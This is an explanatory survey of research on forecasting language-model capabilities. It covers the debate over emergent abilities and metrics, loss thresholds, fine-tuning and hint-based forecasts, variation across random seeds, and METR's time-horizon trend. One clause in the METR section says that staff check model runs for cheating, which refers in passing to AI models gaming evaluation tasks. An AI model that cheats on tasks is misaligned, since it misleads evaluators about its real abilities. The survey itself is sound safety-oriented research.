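One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people often care about all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is useless, and a program written to break into a computer either gets in or doesn't. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Wei has argued that the original reports were sound because only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior member of the Stanford group, instead used a metric that gives partial credit. Both positions are reasonable, because partial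 credit measures a model's progress toward an ability that exact match tests for.

Critics also object that researchers often choose the smoothing metric after seeing the jump. Once all the results are in, they can always find a transformation that turns a rising curve into a straight line, but it is only useful for prediction if they choose it before seeing the large model's score. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta that the Stanford work doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense.

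The objection is weaker against the metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues used. Counting wrong digits is an obvious way to give partial credit. Their other main alternative was the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. OpenAI also chose a smoother quantity, the logarithm of the pass rate, before it knew GPT-4's coding scores.

### Loss thresholds

Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with the same data, tokenizer and architecture. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

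Researchers compared pretraining loss with scores on 12 downstream tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were exam questions and mathematical word problems in each language. On these, the three larger models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, when their scores began to climb. The 28 smaller models stayed close to guessing throughout.

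Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two sets of exam questions with two continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (so lower is better), was already falling before the threshold.

They argue that this early fall didn't reflect any ability to answer the questions. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on option A out of four. It will be right a quarter of the time, and its average Brier score will be 1.5. If it learns to give each option a probability of 25%, its score halves to 0.75, although it still can't tell which answer is right. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of that ability, and the models didn't score that low until after the threshold.

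The same point bears on some of the best evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores on four tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues believe that the Brier scores were divided by the number of options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on these tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. This is an inference from a published graph, but if it is right, the smooth curves mostly reflected models becoming less confident in their guesses.

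Du and colleagues found thresholds in pre-training loss at which scores start to rise gradually from a flat line. The abilities therefore didn't appear all at once, but they couldn't be predicted from models whose loss was still above the threshold, because those models' flat scores don't show where the rise will begin. A forecaster who knows the threshold can use a scaling law to predict when a model will cross it, but Du and colleagues learned its value from models that had already done so.

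The 2.2 threshold also applies only to their training recipe. Lourie and colleagues cite later evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities across sizes, architectures and tokenizers, provided the pretraining data stay fixed. Developers change their data often, so a threshold found for one generation of models may not apply to the next.

### Predicting emergence by fine-tuning

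Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to find a threshold before any model had crossed it. Like Du and colleagues, they saw jumps on two multiple-choice tests even with a continuous metric. Their method uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A model too weak to do a task from a few examples in its prompt may be able to do it after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on more examples makes this possible for weaker models.

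For each amount of fine-tuning data, they fitted a line that stays flat until the pretraining loss falls to some value E and then slopes upwards. They described how E shifts with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, by a formula they call an emergence law:

E = k × (log D)^a + C

The constants k, a and C come from the fit. Reducing D to the handful of examples in a prompt gives a prediction of when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning.

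They tried the method on four standard tests with OpenLLaMA, a series of open models. They fitted the law using only saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored close to chance on all four, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss in every case. They then removed the strongest of the 3-billion-parameter copies to see how early the method could still predict the threshold.

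| Test | How far ahead the prediction worked (ratio of training compute) |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

This is the clearest evidence that forecasters can sometimes predict an ability while every available model still fails at it. But the range is short compared with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's easier forecast of GPT-4's coding scores.

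An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. In a second experiment, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems without fine-tuning. They predicted that the ability would emerge at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to a model of roughly 325 billion parameters (with a range of 250 to 500 billion), about 4.6 times as large. Nobody trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size to test the prediction.

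Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that the model already partly has, or it may speed up a change that more pretraining would eventually cause. They also warn that the method may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills, because a fine-tuning set for one task may not teach the model to combine them.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

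Most scaling studies train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, a number that determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. On some tasks, the runs split into one group that succeeded and another that failed.

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes, one cluster of models did well on the longer sums and another did badly. As model size increased, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of those models.

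Variation between random seeds can make a gradual trend look like a jump. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size might well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability emerged at the third size. Another researcher with different seeds could put the threshold elsewhere. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave an almost straight line and others a sudden leap.

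When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, the two clusters remained, so harsh scoring doesn't explain the split. In their language-model experiments, pretraining loss, the usual scaling measure, had a smooth distribution across seeds with a single peak, so a developer who looked only at the loss could not tell a successful run from a failed one.

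Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open model with 500 million parameters, to random values and retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was MMLU, some runs scored close to zero because they didn't produce valid answers, and others scored 25% or more. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, and in a statistical test, the probability of such a pattern arising from a single cluster was below 0.1%. Every run of a version with 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as guessing or better.

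Since guessing scores 25% on these questions, the two groups differed largely in whether a model had learned to answer in the right format. A third experiment, on English grammar, is more convincing because it compares two complete rules. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted either the correct rule or a simpler wrong one. With six layers, most of the 80 runs applied the correct rule every time and a few applied the wrong one every time. With three layers, the runs clustered around 70% because few consistently applied either rule.

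Zhao and colleagues found a real threshold, but at a smaller size than most runs needed to succeed. Some models with three layers learned to add the longer numbers, and no smaller model ever did. One model's failure therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous ability in models of that size, because another run might succeed.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended this to the course of training. They used the Pythia series of open models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, a model had to complete a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing varied with the seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten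 models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. At the leap, some heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the model saved just before the leap, that model recovered most of the missing performance. This is strong evidence that something inside the model had changed abruptly, because the copying involved no change of metric. However, the saved versions of the model are mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would still look instantaneous. Each test also used a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts can smooth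 out the leaps.

### What the two sides agree on and what still divides them

Both sides accept that large models can do things that small ones can't, and that strict scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues moderated their claim between the preprint and final version of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* The preprint described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the final version calls it possibly responsible for some of them and says that some abilities might genuinely emerge abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that metrics explain some reported cases but not all. It notes that researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside models during training.

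Researchers still disagree about how many abilities emerge suddenly and how many only appear to. The best evidence of abrupt changes comes from small models and simple tasks, because researchers can't afford to train large models hundreds of times. A broad ability such as writing software may combine many small skills that arrive at different times, so it could improve smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly. The quantization theory of Michaud and colleagues explains the smooth fall in loss in the same way. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta that the literature still shows jumps on single-step tasks and with continuous metrics, so "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage".

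Schaeffer and colleagues also use "predictable" differently from Wei. They call an ability predictable if some reasonable measure of it improves smoothly. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, stresses that extrapolating smaller models' scores doesn't easily predict the ability, and that nobody has tested models on every possible task. A better metric can hardly solve the second problem, because a developer can't choose a metric for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

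For abilities that people already know about, changes inside the model may eventually give better warning than test scores. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting when individual training runs would acquire certain abilities, based on an internal change that typically occurred about 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared. But most of the abilities that worry safety researchers have no known precursor like this. The leading laboratories also train each large model only once, so they have no failed runs to compare it with.

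## How well loss forecasts scores on particular tasks

Forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores can fail even when no ability appears suddenly. The Marin project, which trains open language models, forecast the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series to within 0.2%, using 300 times less computing power than the model needed (*About Delphi*). The same model solved 25.9% of the word problems in GSM8K. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (*Hinted Scaling Laws*, 2026) fitted a standard scaling law to the accuracy of the smaller Delphi models. Its forecast for the largest model was 12 to 13 percentage points too low, or about half the true score.

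### How wrong answers weaken the link with loss

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looks for the point at which predictability is lost in the calculations that turn a model's predictions into a score. The study follows each question from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks through those calculations, using five families of open models.

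To score a multiple-choice question, evaluators first convert the model's loss on the text of the right answer into the probability of that answer. They then divide this by the total probability of all the options, because the model also gives some probability to other text. The question counts as correct if the right answer has a larger share than any other option.

At each step, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with the computing power used in training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Dividing by the total for the available options cut that share to 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong cut it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

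The big drop comes when the wrong answers enter the calculation. The table gives an invented example of a question with four options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of wrong answer A | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Probability of wrong answer B | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Probability of wrong answer C | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
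| Right answer's share of the four options | 50% | 36% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability, so its loss on that answer improves. But it gives answer A, which is wrong, six times the probability, so its score falls from 1 to 0. Someone who forecast the loss perfectly would still have predicted the wrong score.

A smoother metric, the Brier score, doesn't help in this example, where it worsens from 0.34 to 0.71. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it didn't restore the lost predictability on real benchmarks either. This qualifies the earlier paper on emergent abilities by some of the same researchers, in which the Brier score smoothed out apparent jumps.

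In real models, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as computing power grows. A larger model is presumably better at recognising what kind of text could be an answer, so it assigns a higher probability to every plausible answer. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because shifts of probability between wrong answers need not cancel out, even when they go in opposite directions. Such a shift changes the score only if one of the wrong answers was close to overtaking the right one. A forecaster would need a separate trend for every wrong answer to every question, and nobody yet knows whether such trends can be extrapolated.

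This mechanism applies to multiple-choice tests. When a model writes its own answer, there is no fixed list of alternatives, but small errors in the forecast loss compound as the answer gets longer.

### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) has the largest collection of curves relating loss to score on single tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models for it, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text datasets. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined the results on all 46 tasks and sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves.

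They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as taking the exponential of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard. The other 28 fell into five groups.

| Type of scaling | What happens as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Scores get worse |
| Non-monotonic | Scores change direction at least once |
| Noisy | Scores improve, but individual results scatter widely |
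| Trendless | Scores show no clear relationship with loss |
| Breakthrough | Scores stay flat, then rise quickly |

Larger models predict text better but can score worse on some tasks, which is called inverse scaling. This can happen when a larger model becomes better at picking up a misleading pattern, as apparently happened with the questions about bets in Hindsight Neglect. GPT-4 reversed the decline on that task, so the whole curve is U-shaped.

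U-shaped curves and curves that stay flat before a breakthrough both have a structural break, a point beyond which a different formula applies. Even accurate measurements from one side of a break are little help in predicting the other. Some researchers use "broken" scaling laws, which allow the slope to change partway along. These can describe a break once there are data from both sides, but a forecaster with data only from small models doesn't know where the break will come or what will follow it.

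The share of all tasks that forecasters can predict could be higher or lower than 39%. Gadre and colleagues' models were small, and larger ones might have shown a clear trend on tasks that were too hard for these. But Lourie, Hu and Cho counted tasks on which a line fitted existing results, which is easier than forecasting new ones. Their finding is still a good reason not to assume that a new task will follow a smooth curve.

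Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the trend can depend on choices that seem unimportant, such as which validation data researchers use. These data are the common text on which they measure loss to compare models trained on different text. The paper compared models trained on C4, a collection of English web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, both groups followed the same curve when the validation data came from C4. When the validation data were computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so models trained on it predict code badly but are no worse at everyday descriptions.

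On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, changing the data used to measure loss reversed the ranking of the models. Those trained on RedPajama seemed better for a given loss on C4 text, while those trained on C4 seemed better for a given loss on code.

How predictable a task looks also depends on how the experiment is set up. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of another project that used ten of the same tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which gave the models more answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the first, because the models in the second covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster who had seen only one of the studies could have misjudged how predictable either task was.

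### Averages over many tasks

Gadre and colleagues' own forecasts were much more successful, because they predicted an average over tasks. They related the average error rate to the loss, L, with this formula:

error rate = ε − k × exp(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit. When the loss is high, the last term is close to zero and the error rate is close to ε, which is roughly what guessing would give. As the loss falls, the last term grows and the error rate drops. Gadre and colleagues first predicted the loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its size and training data, then put the result into this formula. The models used for the fits took about a twentieth as much computing power to train as the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

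The table shows the gap between the predicted and true error rates, as a percentage of the true rate. ARC-Easy is a set of easier science questions, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Training data | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 80% | 29% | 15% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 26% | 5% | 14% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 82% | 26% | 17% | 2.9% |

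Forecasts of the average score were always within 3%, but forecasts for single tasks were off by up to 82%. Irregularities in the individual tasks' curves presumably cancelled out in the average.

The 0.05% error on RedPajama was probably partly luck. It rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues removed the largest model in the fit, which had 1.4 billion parameters. They had also picked the 17 tasks from the original 46 because at least one model with only 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance on each, which gave the method a clear signal from the start.

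An accurate forecast of the average score helps in deciding whether a training run is worth the money, but the average score, like average loss, can hide a large change in one ability. If the forecast is right for 16 tasks and 34 points too low for the seventeenth, the average is off by only 2 points.

### Forecasting one task in two steps

Forecasts for single tasks improve when they use loss measured on the task itself. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) first used a formula like Hoffmann's to predict the loss on a task's correct answers from the model's size and amount of training data. They then converted this loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near chance, rises, and levels off near the maximum.

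Bhagia and colleagues took the sigmoid from Meta's work on Llama 3, where Meta had forecast accuracy on a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge. They say such earlier forecasts needed at least 5% of the target model's computing power.

Bhagia and colleagues tried to cover more tasks with less computing power. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, at four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each with four amounts of data. Training the ladder took about 1% of the computing power used for the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four of eight tasks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of their actual accuracy. The average error over all eight tasks was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy from size and data in one step gave an average error above 30 points.

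The two-step method did worst on ARC-Challenge, where it missed by about 17% of the true score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that wrong answers make scores hard to forecast, but when Bhagia and colleagues changed the first step to also take account of wrong answers, the errors on HellaSwag and MMLU got larger. Forecasters therefore don't yet have a reliable way to deal with wrong answers.

Bhagia and colleagues found a way to tell in advance which forecasts to trust. A model's scores fluctuate from one saved copy to the next, even late in training. They measured how much the loss fluctuated over the last ten saved copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and found that this had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model. A developer can make this check before paying for the large run and set aside tasks on which the small model's results are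 unstable.

The answer format also made scores easier to forecast. Bhagia and colleagues had the models compare the full text of each answer instead of choosing a letter such as A or B, because models can't reliably choose letters until they have several billion parameters. In the letter format, the small models would have scored close to chance on the same questions, so a forecaster would have had almost no trend to extrapolate.

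One-step forecasts can also work for shorter extrapolations. Krajewski and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that they predicted accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in their smaller experiments. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that this approach uses only models that already score above chance.

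### When equal loss means equal ability

The second step, from loss to score, is fitted to one set of models, so it matters whether the fit still holds when a developer changes the training recipe. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *LLMs on the Line* (2025) with more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to downstream tasks, then changed one part of the training recipe at a time.

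Changing the pretraining data substantially moved the curve relating loss to task scores. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture usually made little difference, even when the switch was from a transformer to Mamba, which works quite differently. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect. A developer who keeps the same data can therefore usually redesign the model and still use the old curve.

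Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers, not accuracy. Their curve fitted a Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge well, but the model never did better than chance on the questions, even as its loss kept falling.

In their study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues checked accuracy directly for two designs that differed in where the normalization layers went. On several tasks where small models do better than chance, such as ARC-Easy, both designs followed the same trend, so models with equal loss had similar scores.

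This is compatible with the finding that only 39% of tasks are predictable. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss will probably have similar abilities. But we can't infer from this what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached, because the curve relating loss to task scores may turn downwards or break further along.

Even changing the proportions of the training data can alter the relationship between loss and task scores. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same web text, code, mathematics and other sources. With equal computing power, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Publicly available models with the same average loss on validation text also had different scores.

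Ge and colleagues responded by giving some tokens more weight than others. An ordinary average counts every token equally, although predicting "the" is much weaker evidence of mathematical ability than predicting the next line of a proof. They fitted the weights to the scores of existing models, using only 550 examples of text. In tests on larger models, the mean squared error was around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

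Ge and colleagues also describe an approach that starts from published benchmark scores. It uses principal component analysis to find a few factors that account for most of the differences between models, then relates these factors to computing power and to scores on other tasks. This avoids comparing losses across different training data, but it requires a wide enough range of benchmarks.

The problem is worse for models that also differ in their later training. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how 18 reasoning models from six families would rank on difficult tests of science, mathematics and programming. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the models' scores, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no better than chance.

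The researchers got much better forecasts by feeding worked solutions through each model and recording, for each token, how uncertain the model was and how highly it ranked the token that came next. Combining 80 such measurements raised the correlation to 0.81 on tests kept out of the fit. In a separate experiment, the method forecast accuracy later in a training run with about half the error of other methods, over an 18-fold range of computing power. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the tokens in the important steps of a solution highly, so these measurements can show progress while the test score stays flat.

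### Predictors that learn the shape of the curve

All these methods assume that scores follow a particular kind of curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how a language model's accuracy would change. NeuNeu learned from 144 training runs, with results on 66 tasks for each. It forecasts from the language model's accuracy so far and the probabilities that model gives to 256,000 tokens of text, without averaging them.

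NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard sigmoid curves. It also worked on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training, and on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest in its training data had 1 billion. The standard curves had about four times as much error on new families of models as on new runs of familiar ones, and broken scaling laws transferred to new families no better.

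NeuNeu also had an advantage because it was given the first 20% of each run it forecast. The standard curves did not use this data, though Hu and colleagues partly made up for this by supplying them with the true loss at every later point. About 90% of the improvement remained when NeuNeu used only the early accuracies, without token probabilities. Its results are therefore good evidence that a developer can predict how a run will end soon after it starts, perhaps in time to stop it, but weaker evidence about what anyone could predict beforehand.

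NeuNeu gives a best estimate and an 80% range, which contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time. Its stated uncertainty was therefore nearly right for the kinds of model and task that Hu and colleagues tested. They tested only classification tasks, and they expect that tasks with longer written answers may behave differently. Some tests remained hard to predict. NeuNeu's average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag but 5.3 on BoolQ, which Bhagia and colleagues had left out of their study because it was too noisy.

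### Forecasts from models that score near zero

Van Adrichem and colleagues' method works even when the small models fail almost every question, which is when safety researchers most need a forecast. The researchers give the models hints of adjustable strength. A hint can be the first part of a worked solution, the whole solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on the choice of each token. When the hint strength is zero, the models take the original test.

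Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints got stronger, even for models that scored close to zero without them. Stronger hints also had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, the law that van Adrichem and colleagues fitted is:

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of the computing power, H is the hint level and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, for example, raising the hint level by 0.5 would have the same effect as using ten times as much computing power. The version they used for forecasts adds a floor and a ceiling. They fitted it to small models at every hint level, then set H to zero and C to the value for the large model.

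The forecast of the largest Delphi model's score on GSM8K was within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%, and it used only models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to predict performance on the same benchmark, and their method worked for models trained with up to 3.9 times the computing power, though the models were different. Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, a standard curve fitted to two small models predicted that a larger one would score nearly 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The larger model scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

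These results are the best so far for models that score near zero, but the accurate Delphi forecast relied on a stronger model that shared Delphi's tokenizer and was given the solutions. It also relied on training several copies of each small model with different random seeds. With one copy of each, the average error over nine forecasts was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. The two simpler kinds of hint erred in opposite directions when forecasting more than about ten times ahead, and their average was accurate largely because the errors offset each other. Only Delphi was a series designed for studying scaling, with a single data recipe, so a long forecast has been properly tested only once.

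There is also some doubt about what to measure when scores are close to zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, by how often a single attempt succeeded and by how often at least one of 50 attempts did. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). For a task such as breaking into a computer, where an attacker can keep trying, the second measure may matter more.

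### Abilities that have no benchmark

A forecast for one task is most reliable when the small and large models share the same training data and the test gives stable scores. The small models also need to show some progress, either in their scores or in how they respond to hints and worked solutions. The curve must not break between the small models and the large one, but nobody can rule out a break from the small models alone.

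If a dangerous ability has no benchmark, a developer can meet only the first of these conditions. A new model with the same loss as an older one trained on the same data probably has no major ability that the older one lacked. But developers usually train larger models to reach a lower loss, and they often change the data as well. Without test questions, there are no correct answers on which to measure loss and no scores to fit, so the developer can't use either the two-step method or a learned predictor. The developer can still measure general loss, but it doesn't indicate which abilities will improve.

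Training after pretraining adds to the uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that instruction tuning and similar methods can substantially change a model's scores without any change in pretraining compute. Most of the ladder forecasts were for models that had not yet gone through this training, unlike the models the public uses.

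Developers can build tests for dangers that people already anticipate, such as hacking, but testing can be expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a leading model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network costs $3,000 to $5,000, and a forecast would need many attempts by many models. They suggest that hints could help here too, by replaying the first part of a successful attack and letting the model finish it, but they haven't tried this on any safety test. It would also require that a person or another model had already completed the attack.

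## What trends across released models predict

Governments and other outsiders can rarely train a series of small models to forecast how a large one will perform. They can still test finished models from several companies, plot each model's ability against its release date and extend the line, even though the companies seldom disclose the data or computing power they used. Because the training recipe also changes from model to model, the trend reflects the combined effect of growth in computing power, better algorithms, new kinds of training and larger budgets. It may not continue at the same rate if any of these speeds up or slows down.

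### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking long trends because scores start near the floor, climb and then flatten. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) illustrates this with the exam questions in MMLU. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, a scale with no maximum score. A model's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

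METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model tools and runs it six times on every task, and staff check the runs for cheating. It fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

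Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. It will complete 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon will be 30 minutes, and its 99% horizon just over one minute. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

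A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knew the code would usually be faster.

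It is less certain how well the scale measures difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose at a nearly constant rate. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch may explain some of the early growth in horizons.

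The rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As with the flaws in Kaplan's small models, a bias changes the slope only if it varies along the trend line, for example by growing with task length. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR introduced such a bias by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, but lacked the data to test for it.

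### Earlier extrapolations and what happened

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025.

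METR's early data supported two quite different forecasts of that result. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". The first two rows of the table start from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 and project it forward at each rate. The next two are forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR.

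| Basis of the forecast | Date forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | November 2026 | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | November 2026 | 32 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
| Cotra, March 2026 | End of 2026 | Over 100 hours |
| METR's measurement | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The long-run trend was based on more data, but its forecast was about four times too low. The faster rate gave a forecast close to the actual result, but in early 2025 it was based on roughly a year of models, so a cautious forecaster could reasonably have treated it as noise.

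*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) withdrew the January forecast after seven weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had just received an estimate of about 12 hours, up from a previous record of about five. But the estimate's 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set contained only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The withdrawn forecast looks better than its replacement when compared with METR's November figures. That comparison is not quite fair to the replacement, because it concerned tasks like those in the old set and METR has since moved to harder ones.

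Successive horizons are also hard to compare because the tasks changed. If the estimates of 12 hours in February and 27 hours in November were both exact, the horizon would have taken almost eight months to double, more than twice METR's figure of 3.6 months. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the older set of tasks.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Some arguments in early 2025 implied that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by that August. ryan_greenblatt had found these arguments reasonably compelling, but noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of eight hours. Progress had sped up more gradually, as the horizon's doubling time fell to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. Extending the recent trend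 has so far worked better than trusting the long-run average or expecting a sudden break from it, though this record covers less than two years.

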